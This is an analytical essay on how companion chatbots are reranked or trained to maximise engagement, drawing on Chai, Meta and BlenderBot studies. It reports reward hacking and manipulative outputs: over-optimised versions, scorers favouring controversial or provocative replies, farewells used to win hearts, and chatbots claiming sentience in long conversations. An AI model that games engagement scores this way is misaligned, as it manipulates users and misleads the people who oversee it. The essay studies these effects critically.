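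Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 replies to one prompt. Their scorer was accurate except among its top-rated replies, where they made higher scores correspond to lower true quality. Even when this reversal covered only the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen $\lambda$ did 10% better than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more drafts. They also proposed best-of-Poisson, which randomly varies the number of drafts from message to message, and a method for tuning all these rules. The tuning requires true scores for a sample of replies. To supply them, a company that selects replies for engagement would need some measure of benefit to users, which it could also use to train the scorer.

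Pessimistic rules lower the scores of replies that the scorer is likely to have misjudged. The method of Huang and colleagues sets a score threshold for each message and accepts a draft with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. The top-scored draft is the most likely to be accepted, but the system may send another. Huang and colleagues prove that performance stays above a fixed level no matter how many drafts the system generates.

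Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual replies. They train a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly when a reply is unlike those it has seen, so they use its error $u$ to lower the score:

$$s' = s - \lambda u$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N reached 79.3% accuracy at its best and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the small network had never seen, plain best-of-N ended at 1.7% and selection by the combined score at 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical draft did best, at 22.1%.

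The benefit may also depend on the type of scoring error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined soft selection in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. With 75 candidates, no single setting worked best for both safety and task success under every type of error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

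In engagement reranking, both approaches would guard against unusual drafts with inflated scores. They would do little about flattery or reproach if the chatbot often produces such replies and the scorer correctly predicts that users will answer them. A penalty for unusual replies could even favour a common manipulative reply over a kind but unusual one.

### How the effect compounds

The system selects a reply at every turn, so small changes add up within a conversation. Suppose 1% of drafts have a certain trait. If the system generates and sends a single draft each time, a conversation of 11 replies has about a 10% chance of including at least one with that trait. If it generates four drafts each time and always picks one with the trait whenever there is one, the chance is 36%, even if nothing carries over from one turn to the next.

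The style of a selected reply probably carries over to later ones, because the chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies and language models tend to continue the style of the text before them. Suppose one reproachful reply in the history raises the share of reproachful drafts from 10% to 20%. If the system generates four drafts and sends a reproachful one whenever there is one, the chance of sending another reproach rises from 34% to 59%. A second reproach would then make a third more likely still. The doubling is hypothetical, and the published studies of engagement reranking described here do not measure how strong this imitation is.

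Reranking also creates a slower feedback loop, because the replies it picks end up in the logs that train the next scorer. These logs can correct the score of an overrated kind of reply, since the app sends many examples and the new labels record that users left. Underrated replies are harder to correct because the system rarely sends them. In the example of the quarrel, a good night reaches the user about once in 80 messages, so the next scorer has little data on how users respond to it. If a harmful reply keeps users talking, the new logs support its high score.

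The effect of selection compounds when a company also trains the chatbot on the selected replies. Sessa and colleagues show that $M$ rounds of best-of-$N$ are equivalent to one round of best-of-$N^M$ on the original model. Two rounds of picking from four drafts therefore equal one round with 16, and three rounds equal one with 64. A kind of reply that starts at 10% of drafts and always wins would reach 34% after the first round, 81% after the second and 99.9% after the third. This calculation assumes that the scorer stays the same and that each new model reproduces the selected replies perfectly, so any real system would change more slowly.

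*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs after a reward model has selected among them, the process maximises the expected reward. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in which users choose among K outputs, the next generative model learns from the chosen ones, and users' preferences drift towards what it produces. Training only on chosen outputs can lead to lock-in, where an output with a large enough head start takes over completely and users come to prefer it. A larger K speeds this up. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside source prevents lock-in and leads to the same final mix from any starting point. The researchers confirmed the pattern with small image and text models, but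 they assumed the drift in taste and didn't observe it in chatbot users.

Meta has run a loop of this general form over 15 versions of its character models. Nie and colleagues repeat their rejection sampling on recent traffic for each new model, and they say each update must be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting. They cap each character at 3% of the conversations so that a few popular characters don't dominate. They also filter the pairs of replies used to train their main reward model by differences in length and number of emoji, so that the model doesn't learn to reward these superficial features. Annotators' preferences supply the main score, so Meta's loop does not amplify predicted engagement alone.

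### How strong is reranking compared with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The training program looks for the distribution of replies $\pi'$ that maximises

$$E_{\pi'}[s] - \beta\, D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

A large penalty weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the over-optimisation curve) keeps the model close to its starting point. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N is the exact solution to a problem of this form with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, provided that the reward depends on a reply's rank among possible drafts and not on its raw score. The penalty weight is 1/3 for four drafts and 1/15 for 16. In this sense, reranking is reinforcement learning with a strong restraint that weakens as the number of drafts grows.

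Reinforcement learning can change a chatbot's replies more than reranking does, without generating more drafts per message. Suppose a manipulative line appears in one draft out of 10,000. A reranker that always ranked it first would send it about once in 2,500 messages when choosing from four drafts, and would need about 6,900 drafts per message to send it half the time. Reinforcement learning can raise the line's probability a little with each update until the chatbot routinely writes it in a single draft.

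Experiments give a less one-sided comparison of best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N both to improve replies and to over-optimise them, so equal divergence in nats doesn't mean equal optimisation. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the small scorer, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak of true quality. Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-N and an idealised form of reinforcement learning had the same relation to training data. But the idealised form only reweighted replies the original model had already produced, so it could not show what happens when training leads a chatbot to new ones. Meta's version 12, which scored highly but failed its live test, is a real example of how reinforcement learning can make a scorer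 less reliable.

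## Does it make people talk longer and come back?

On Chai's app, reranking made people talk longer and made them more likely to come back. Irvine and colleagues compared the chatbot with and without reranking, which usually chose among four drafts of each reply. They drew the two groups at random from new and existing users and tracked them for twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 conversations by then. They mainly measured mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in one conversation. The app's audience changed with the time of day and the time of year, so the team compared only groups tested at the same time and reported the differences as percentages.

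### Longer conversations

The first scorers had small effects. One with 82 million parameters, trained on 165,000 logged replies, lengthened conversations by 2.2%. Another, built on the language model GPT-2 and trained on 125,000 replies, lengthened them by 8.8%. When GPT-2 scorers were trained on datasets of 62,000 to 24 million replies, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, which reached about 50% with the full set. Fourteen of those points came from having the scorer read the last 256 tokens instead of the last three exchanges. A tenfold increase in the scorer's size added only 5 points.

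The gain in conversation length also depended on which label the scorer was trained to predict. With 12 million rows of training data, a scorer that predicted whether the user would continue lengthened conversations by 50.9%, and one that predicted whether the user would ask for a different reply lengthened them by 20.6%. The best scorer trained on star ratings, which predicted a rating of at least three stars, lengthened them by 9.8%. The one that predicted the full four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, well within its margin of error.

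A gain of 51% is near the top of the range. One small scorer, trained on the combined label (the user continues and does not retry), lengthened conversations by 28% in one test and 37% in another. The stated margins of 1.3 and 2.9 points are too small to easily explain the difference, so the effect probably depends on who is using the app at the time. The test that found 37% also included Pygmalion, a differently tuned version of the same six-billion-parameter chatbot. Switching to Pygmalion without a scorer lengthened conversations by 16%, less than half the gain from adding the scorer to the original chatbot. Doing both lengthened them by 54%, close to the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the scorer was just as useful with another chatbot's drafts.

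Comparing more drafts lengthened conversations further. Conversations were 6.9% longer with eight drafts than with four, and 13.6% longer with 16. Chai Research wrote on its blog that it could not feasibly test 32 because users would have had to wait too long. To measure the effect of waiting, the team artificially delayed replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds by 6.1%. By these figures, the advantage of eight drafts over four disappears if they take a little over two seconds longer to produce, assuming the measured 6.9% does not already include some delay.

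Irvine and colleagues explain in an appendix that they averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages, because a few very long ones would otherwise dominate the average. But if reranking stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation drops out and the average falls. The published gains therefore leave out the longest conversations, where one would first look for people who find it hard to stop.

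Irvine and colleagues' abstract reports a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%", but the largest gain in the body of the paper is 54%, for Pygmalion with a scorer. The higher figure may come from multiplying two separate results, a factor of 1.509 for a scorer and a further factor of 1.136 for 16 drafts. Their product is 1.71, or a gain of 71%, but the paper doesn't test that combination. According to the abstract, the 70% also "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the scorer that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%.

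The paper is unfinished in other ways. One result reads "X%", another has a margin of "±X%", a dataset has "X M samples", a drafting note about adding a line of explanation remains in the text, and one table appears twice. These errors suggest that nobody checked the manuscript closely, though they don't make the measurements wrong. The people who wrote the paper also worked for or with a company that advertises its chatbots as engaging.

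### After thirty days

For the retention test, the team assigned new users to one of four versions of the chatbot and kept them on it for 30 days. One version had no scorer, and the other three had small GPT-2 scorers trained on different labels. The figures below are relative to the version without a scorer.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
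| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying rates. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the combined scorer would raise that to about 13. Its advantage grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so it grew about as much between day 5 and day 30 as between day 1 and day 5.

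All three scorers increased both conversation length and retention, so length was a fair guide to whether reranking worked at all. It was a poor guide to which scorer worked best, because the continuation scorer lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The retry scorer barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many additional users as the continuation scorer.

Chai's usual procedure risked this mistake because a system went on to a 30-day test only if it lengthened conversations more than the previous best scorer had. A scorer that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would have had little chance of passing, however much it improved retention. The team ran the month-long test anyway because it suspected that avoiding retries might improve retention in a way that conversation length did not capture.

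It is less clear why the two measures diverged. One plausible explanation is that a question or a cliffhanger can draw one more message out of a user who is losing interest, while an irritating reply lastingly worsens the user's opinion of the app. A scorer trained on retries learns to avoid irritating replies. If this fully explained the difference, the retry scorer should have cut retries the most, but it cut them slightly less than the other two did. It may have prevented especially bad replies without much changing the total number of retries. Readers can't test this explanation against others because Irvine and colleagues did not publish the replies that each scorer chose.

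Part of the divergence could also come from a change in the mix of users. If replies chosen by a scorer lead less interested users to stay for the month, and those users have short conversations, the average conversation length falls even if nobody talks less.

The better scorer also depends on what a company wants. Suppose that users who remain on day 30 each start the same number of conversations, and that conversations that day match each scorer's average length for the month. The continuation scorer would then raise the total number of messages that day by 39% (1.236 × 1.121), the retry scorer by 29% and the combined scorer by 52%. A company paid by the message might prefer the continuation scorer to the retry scorer, and a company that sells monthly subscriptions might prefer the reverse. The combined scorer is better than either one for both companies.

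The paper doesn't define its ± figures. If they are standard errors, the retry scorer's lead over the continuation scorer is about twice the standard error of the difference, and the combined scorer's lead over the retry scorer could easily be chance. The evidence that some form of reranking improved retention is much stronger than the evidence for the order of the three scorers. Both findings come from a single test on one app, with a chatbot that was weak by later standards. A scorer that filters out nonsense helps more when the chatbot often writes nonsense, so the gains might be smaller with a better model.

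### Meta's character models

The other large set of live results comes from Meta and concerns training rather than reranking. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight came after.

Each new version begins with recent conversations, which the team filters for safety and privacy and thins out so that near-duplicates do not dominate. Trained annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. From their choices the team trains a preference model that gives each reply a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that an annotator would prefer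 reply 1 to reply 2:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%. The scoring model then helps select the replies used to train the next chatbot. A larger model that Meta never released to users wrote some of these replies. After that stage, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to raise the same kind of score.

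Meta uses predictions of what users will do only as additional scores for ranking candidate training examples. Its main reward is a paid annotator's opinion of what is engaging, which is hard to predict. When three annotators judged each pair and all agreed, the trained preference models picked the same reply 71 to 73% of the time, up from 67% before training. They matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, and training hardly helped.

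Meta tested each post-launch version for seven days against the model then in use and reported two outcomes. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all. The last two columns of the table give the win rate, which is how often a preference model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. Meta calculated it separately for users' conversations and for those held by its own staff and contractors.

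| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

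Nie and colleagues summarise these tests as seven successes out of eight. Seven versions improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both, because breadth fell slightly in version 8 and depth fell in version 12. On each measure, five of the gains had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero.

Depth leaves out anyone who was inactive all week, so it can rise when light users quit. Suppose 50 light users send two messages each and 50 heavy users send 20 each, an average of 11. If ten light users quit, the average among the rest rises to 12, though nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall in that case, so the large gains in versions 11, 13 and 14, where both measures rose, are more convincing than a rise in depth alone.

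Better scoring of replies was only one of the changes between versions. Nie and colleagues attribute all of version 9's gain in breadth to image generation on request. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unasked, which the team calls the main source of that version's 2.1% gain. Two narrower experiments changed only the training. In one, training the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. In the other, a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%.

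Version 12, the most instructive of the eight, was the biggest improvement Meta had made by the preference model's estimate, with its replies winning 70.7% of comparisons in users' conversations. In the internal conversations, its replies won only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. Engagement also fell slightly, so this was over-optimisation even by the company's own standard.

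After this failure the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that ceiling is thin, since version 11 had exceeded it and was a success. Version 14 also exceeded it, at 68.1%, after the team adopted the rule, and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Nie and colleagues nevertheless write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and elsewhere they put the limit at 70%. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14, and no more than 6 for the others.

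The share of replies with a positive tone, as judged by another language model, rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8. Nie and colleagues say the increase continued to version 15, but their detailed results stop at version 8, and the 33% rise they report matches the change up to that point. Most of this rise came by version 7, before the public launch, so it is due more to annotators and internal testers than to the behaviour of the public.

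Nie and colleagues give an inconsistent account of emoji. Their text describes a sharp increase around versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. But their detailed results show the share of replies with emoji falling from 27.8% in version 1 to 16.7% in version 12, with no figures after that. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of how such habits spread. The team removed all emoji from the text before the preference model scored it, so that the model could not reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the chatbot imitating earlier turns in the conversation. The same kind of imitation could make reranked replies reinforce one another, although in this experiment the chatbot was also being retrained. "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown"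 also became habits, each appearing in 3 to 4% of replies until the team cleaned up the training data.

Neither company reported whether any of this was good for users, including how they felt, slept or got on with other people, or whether they wished they had spent less time on the app. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, ratings and retention. Nie and colleagues write that their characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, and they monitored safety violations, needless refusals, preachiness and the tone of the chatbot's replies. The closest measure of benefit to users is a thumbs-up or a four-star rating, which records an immediate reaction to one message.

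### What is in use now

Chai continued to rerank replies after 2023. *Blending Is All You Need* describes 30-day tests in which the app picked one of three small chatbots at random for each reply. Each chatbot used a reward model to choose its replies. The mixture kept more users than GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI. None of the small chatbots was tested without a reward model, so the tests can't show what the reward model contributed. The size of the groups is also uncertain, because the paper gives 10,000 users in the text and 5,000 beneath a chart.

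The most specific later account is an interview with Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, published in early 2025 as Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI*. Beauchamp said that Chai always generated 16 replies and sent the one that a reward model rated best. The simplest version of that model predicted whether the user would respond. Moving from four drafts to 16 makes the selection considerably stronger. The app had 1.4 million daily users at the time.

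Beauchamp also said that Chai had cut its testing time from 30 days to about three hours by showing each new model to 5,000 users and collecting their ratings. This lets a small team test at least a hundred models a week. But the ratings are another quick substitute, like conversation length, and they replace the 30-day measure that had exposed conversation length's weakness. Beauchamp gave no figures in the interview on how well a few hours of ratings predict who will still be using the app a month later.

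Since then the company has described its methods only in outline. In a June 2025 press release carried by the television station WFMJ, it listed best-of-N sampling among the techniques that led to "more engaging conversations and longer Day-30 retention". The *Applied Research* page on CHAI's website lists rejection sampling and reward models among its methods and links better AI to higher engagement and revenue. On its news page, CHAI reports sustained reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and introduces a talk about its models with the words "optimizing for user retention". Drafting 16 replies with a model of that size would be expensive, and the company has not disclosed whether it still drafts that many or now relies on training instead. In July 2026, CHAI (2026) announced that a new version of the app was in App Store review and that Beauchamp considered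 it the safest yet.

Meta's published pipeline uses its scorers only before release and does not rerank replies live. Character.AI and Replika have not published comparable accounts of how they train their models or choose replies.

MiniMax has disclosed how it interprets retries and session length on Talkie, but not whether it uses a score to pick the reply a user sees. Apple removed the app worldwide in November 2026 over sexual content, after an investigation into its conversations with children. Talkie had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. Company documents seen by the investigators put average use of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart at more than 70 minutes a day, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Such long sessions do not show how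 an app chooses its replies, because they could equally come from the characters, the stories, a model trained for engagement or the kind of person who downloads such an app.

The way replies appear on screen gives outsiders one small clue about whether an app ranks them. Many chatbots display a reply word by word while the model is still writing it, which means the app can't have compared finished drafts first. Beauchamp explained that Chai's replies appear all at once because the app does compare finished drafts. But an app may show a whole reply at once without having ranked anything, and it could also rank finished drafts and then display the chosen one word by word.

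## What kinds of reply do engagement scores favour?

The kinds of reply a scorer favours depend on which signal it predicts. A scorer trained on whether users write again tends to pick questions and may also pick provocative remarks. One trained on heart reactions does nearly the opposite, favouring cheerful replies and farewells. Two studies inspected the replies themselves. Pang and colleagues reranked a chatbot's drafts, and Han and colleagues used an engagement score to train a chatbot.

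### Reranking BlenderBot's drafts

Pang and colleagues trained six scorers, each on a different label, using logs that contained 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from August 2022 to January 2023. BlenderBot then wrote 20 drafts for each test message, and each scorer picked one. Five hired judges compared each pick with an ordinary BlenderBot reply to the same message and voted for the more sensible, engaging and friendly reply.

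The team also had the language model GPT-3.5 check 200 picked replies per scorer for several traits, including whether a reply asked for information, strayed off topic, contained anything controversial or was unfriendly towards the user. Its answers to these questions matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, the win margin is the share of comparisons that the picked reply won minus the share it lost.

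| How the reply was picked | Win margin | Asks for information | Off topic | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | – | 32.5% | 11.5% | 17% | 9% |
| BlenderBot's own probability | +3 | 43% | 13.5% | 16% | 7% |
| User replies | −1 | 47.5% | 16% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 20 words or more | +12 | 46% | 15% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Next message has 5 words or more | +5 | 56% | 13% | 19% | 9.5% |
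| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 60% | 14.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41% | 11% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joyful, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49% | 12% | 8.5% | 6% |

The scorer that predicted whether the user would reply picked the most controversial replies, and the judges liked its picks no better than ordinary ones. The team suggests it chose controversial messages because they might provoke the user into answering again. The joy scorer halved the rate of controversial replies and won more comparisons than it lost.

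That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Nobody sent the picked replies to users, so the table shows what the scorers rank highly, which may not be what keeps people talking. The reply scorer also gave ordinary BlenderBot replies an average 95.7% chance of an answer, compared with 99.9% for its own picks. When nearly every draft looks certain to get an answer, tiny differences in score decide which one is picked, and many of those differences may be noise. The gap was much wider for the scorer for messages of at least 20 words, whose average prediction rose from 33% for ordinary replies to 71% for its picks.

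### Could the differences be chance?

Two hundred replies is a small sample. A rate of 17% is 34 replies and a rate of 24.5% is 49, so the headline increase in controversy amounts to 15 replies. A standard way to judge such a gap is to divide it by the amount of random variation one would expect if the two true rates were equal:

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $\bar p$ is their average and $n$ is 200. For the rise in controversial replies, $z$ is 1.85, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The same calculation gives the following results for other pairs.

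| Trait and comparison | Rates | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial, reply scorer and no reranking | 24.5% and 17% | 6% |
| Controversial, reply scorer and BlenderBot's probability | 24.5% and 16% | 3% |
| Unfriendly, reply scorer and no reranking | 12.5% and 9% | 26% |
| Controversial, joy scorer and no reranking | 8.5% and 17% | 1% |
| Controversial, reply scorer and joy scorer | 24.5% and 8.5% | 0.002% |

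The rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance, and the rise in controversial ones is borderline. The gap between the reply scorer and the joy scorer is unlikely to be chance. The published results allow 168 comparisons between pairs of rows, so some large gaps will appear by luck, but multiplying this gap's probability of 0.002% by 168 still gives only about 0.3%. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that the choice of signal changes how controversial the picks are, but weaker that predicting replies makes a chatbot more controversial than it was.

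GPT-3.5's mistakes add some uncertainty. Random mistakes would make differences between scorers harder to detect, but consistent ones could create a false difference, for instance if GPT-3.5 tended to class blunt questions as unfriendly.

The win margins make the judges' preferences look like stronger evidence than they are. Pang and colleagues first collected 100 comparisons per scorer, then another 100 only for scorers that were far enough ahead, which makes a lucky early lead more likely to be reported as a success. They report the margins for joy and for 20-word messages as significant at the 5% level, but a simple two-sided test on the published percentages gives p-values of about 10% for joy and 5% for 20-word messages. Both scorers had smaller leads, of 4 and 7.5 points, over replies picked by BlenderBot's own probability. If each of those figures is based on 200 comparisons, chance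 could explain either lead.

The scorers' leads over BlenderBot widened when the team removed picks that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The joy scorer's lead rose from 9.5 to 16.8 points. This suggests that filtering out such replies would help, but the team removed them only from the scorers' picks and not from BlenderBot's replies, so some of the improvement comes from an uneven comparison.

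### Why questions win

A question is the simplest way to get another message, because it invites an answer and ignoring it can feel rude. Five of the six engagement scorers selected requests for information more often than ranking by BlenderBot's own probability did.

The second row of the table is a useful control because BlenderBot's probability doesn't take users' reactions into account. Choosing replies by that probability still raised the share of requests for information from 32.5% to 43%. One likely reason is that a question such as "What do you do for a living?" fits almost any conversation, so a language model gives it a high probability. The reply scorer reached 47.5%, but the 4.5-point difference from the control could easily be due to chance. The two methods may favour questions for different reasons, but the reply scorer's figure alone is poor evidence that an engagement score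 makes a chatbot ask more questions.

The two sentiment scorers offer better evidence. The one whose label counts neutral messages as well as positive ones picked requests for information 60% of the time, and the one whose label counts only positive messages picked them 41% of the time. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 7,000 tries. Most answers to an ordinary question are neutral. If a chatbot asks where a user grew up, "I grew up in a small town near Leeds" gets a 1 under the looser label and a 0 under the stricter one. A seemingly minor choice about how to label neutral messages can therefore change how often the chatbot asks questions.

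Off-topic requests for information made up 3% of ordinary replies but 8% of those chosen using three of the scorers, including the joy scorer. The researchers suggest this is because a slightly irrelevant question can still keep the user engaged.

Other work gives weak support to the link between questions and longer exchanges. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) compared two versions of a persuasive chatbot, one of which adapted to physiological readings from the user. The adaptive version put a question mark in 67.9% of its replies, compared with 91.9% for the other version, and its conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. The adaptation may also have shortened them in other ways. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) used logs of conversations with language models to compare questions that expressed curiosity with other questions asked in similar circumstances. Users generally wrote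 longer answers to the curious questions and explored the subject more, but results varied between datasets, and there was no consistent change in how often users asked a question back.

Chai's staff appear to have discussed an extreme case in MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), a podcast episode that the company sponsored to recruit engineers. The episode featured Chai's founder and two of its engineers, and a summary of it mentions AI that starts ending every message with a question once trained to maximise engagement. The summary gives no figures and doesn't identify the model, so this is an anecdote, but it comes from people with an interest in making the method look good.

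Reranking alone could produce such a habit. If a third of a chatbot's drafts contain a question, a set of 16 drafts will include at least one question 99.8% of the time, so a scorer that always ranked questions first would nearly always pick one. BlenderBot's reply scorer favoured questions much less strongly, picking a request for information from 20 drafts less than half the time.

Users can tire of constant questions, but a scorer based only on the next message cannot detect this until they start to leave. According to a software-generated summary of *Blurring Reality*, Chai mixes several models partly to counter repetitive questioning and flattery. *Blending Is All You Need* claims that mixing makes replies more diverse, but it measures engagement and retention and doesn't count questions. Switching between chatbots will vary the conversation less if their reward models all rank questions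 first.

### Why provocation can win

The continuation label gives a reply a 1 if the user sends another message, whether the user is pleased or angry. A reply that prompts "That's a horrible thing to say" therefore gets a 1. Length labels have the same weakness, but the joy label gives the same outburst a 0.

See and Manning found that Chirpy Cardinal's users were more likely to end a conversation or topic after an insulting reply. A scorer trained on continuation should therefore learn to avoid such insults, but still favour remarks that are just irritating or surprising enough for users to answer.

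*Polite But Boring?* (2026) provides some indirect support for this. It compared a direct style, a polite style, and a style with hesitations and slips that seemed to reveal what the chatbot was thinking, each used to comment on people's decisions. The polite style caused less anger, but participants described being bored and disengaged. Participants resisted the style with slips more, but it also surprised them more, and they commented on its humour and personality. The study recorded people's impressions, not how long they would have kept talking, but it suggests that a chatbot can become more annoying and more interesting at the same time.

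Some users of Chai's app look for conflict. Its founder, Beauchamp, told Latent Space that people "love to fight" and that users had created a whole category of hostile characters, such as a playground bully. Someone who opens a conversation with a bully has asked for insults, so a reply scorer that favours insults there may be giving that person what they want. But the same scorer also ranks replies from characters that play friends or mentors. Since it learns from text, it could predict that users will answer hostile replies from those characters too, unless its training data clearly separate the two settings.

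Engagement scores may favour other content in the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that conversations lasted longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient, and after it ascribed grand significance to something. The analysis adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but these are still correlations. A scorer can rank drafts that claim sentience higher if they resemble replies from long conversations, even when they don't prolong the conversation.

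### Hearts favour warmth and farewells

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI, starting from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3, using scores for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of a heart. For each training message, the model wrote four drafts, and the training program updated it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Three versions differed only in the weight given to the heart score, while the helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

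Users then talked to one of the three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on heart score | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million replies instead of 1,000. The team's 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 19% to 37%, and for the 9.7% increase from about 1% to 19%. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, and some users give hearts much more freely than others, so the true uncertainty is wider. The 28% increase would probably still be statistically significant if the calculation accounted for this, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

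The team reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The difference between two scores is more informative. Under the earlier formula for annotators' preferences, a reply that scores 0.25 lower than another would win 44% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.07 lower would win 48%. Annotators would therefore notice the loss of helpfulness under the heavier weight, but would still often prefer its replies. The safety figures come from prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so they are weak evidence of how common unsafe replies were in everyday use.

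Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the average length of their replies changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they were also most common in the training data. Meta AI is a general assistant, so a heart score might change replies more on an app that people use mainly for company.

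The researchers read the training data, which suggested that users give hearts mainly for an encouraging tone, a pleasant end to the conversation, or a factual answer that seems correct. The scorer learned to recognise tone and endings but was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Training the chatbot on its score therefore pushed it towards the features of well-liked replies that are easy to recognise from the wording. One of the highest-scored replies told the user to "know you're loved".

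Hearts cluster at the end of conversations, so the scorer learned to give high scores to goodbyes even when the user isn't leaving. In one example, the high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was that it had been nice chatting. In another, the version with the heaviest heart weight replied with "bye" five times in a row to someone who typed gibberish and then "ok". Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version without the heart score.

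A reranker could reach a similar overall rate of farewells without any training. If 0.72% of drafts contain "bye" and the scorer always ranks those drafts first, choosing from four drafts gives a rate of 2.8%, the same as in the most heavily trained version. This is an upper limit, since a real heart scorer would not always do so. Han and colleagues treat the farewells as a limit on how much weight they can give the heart score, because repeated goodbyes may get hearts now but reduce engagement later. They don't report whether conversations became shorter.

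### Opposite choices from the same drafts

Heart scores and continuation scores can rank the same replies differently. When a user told Meta AI that the day was going badly, the version without the heart score offered to listen and ended with "What's on your mind?" The reply with the higher heart score made a similar offer but ended by saying that tough times are temporary and listing places to get help. A continuation scorer would probably have ranked the reply with the closing question higher.

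In the invented example of the quarrel with a sister, reranking by a continuation score picks "What did she say to you?", while reranking by a heart score would probably pick the good night. The good night happens to suit a user who is going to bed. If the user had written "I had a fight with my sister and I need to talk", favouring warm endings could cut off a conversation the user wanted.

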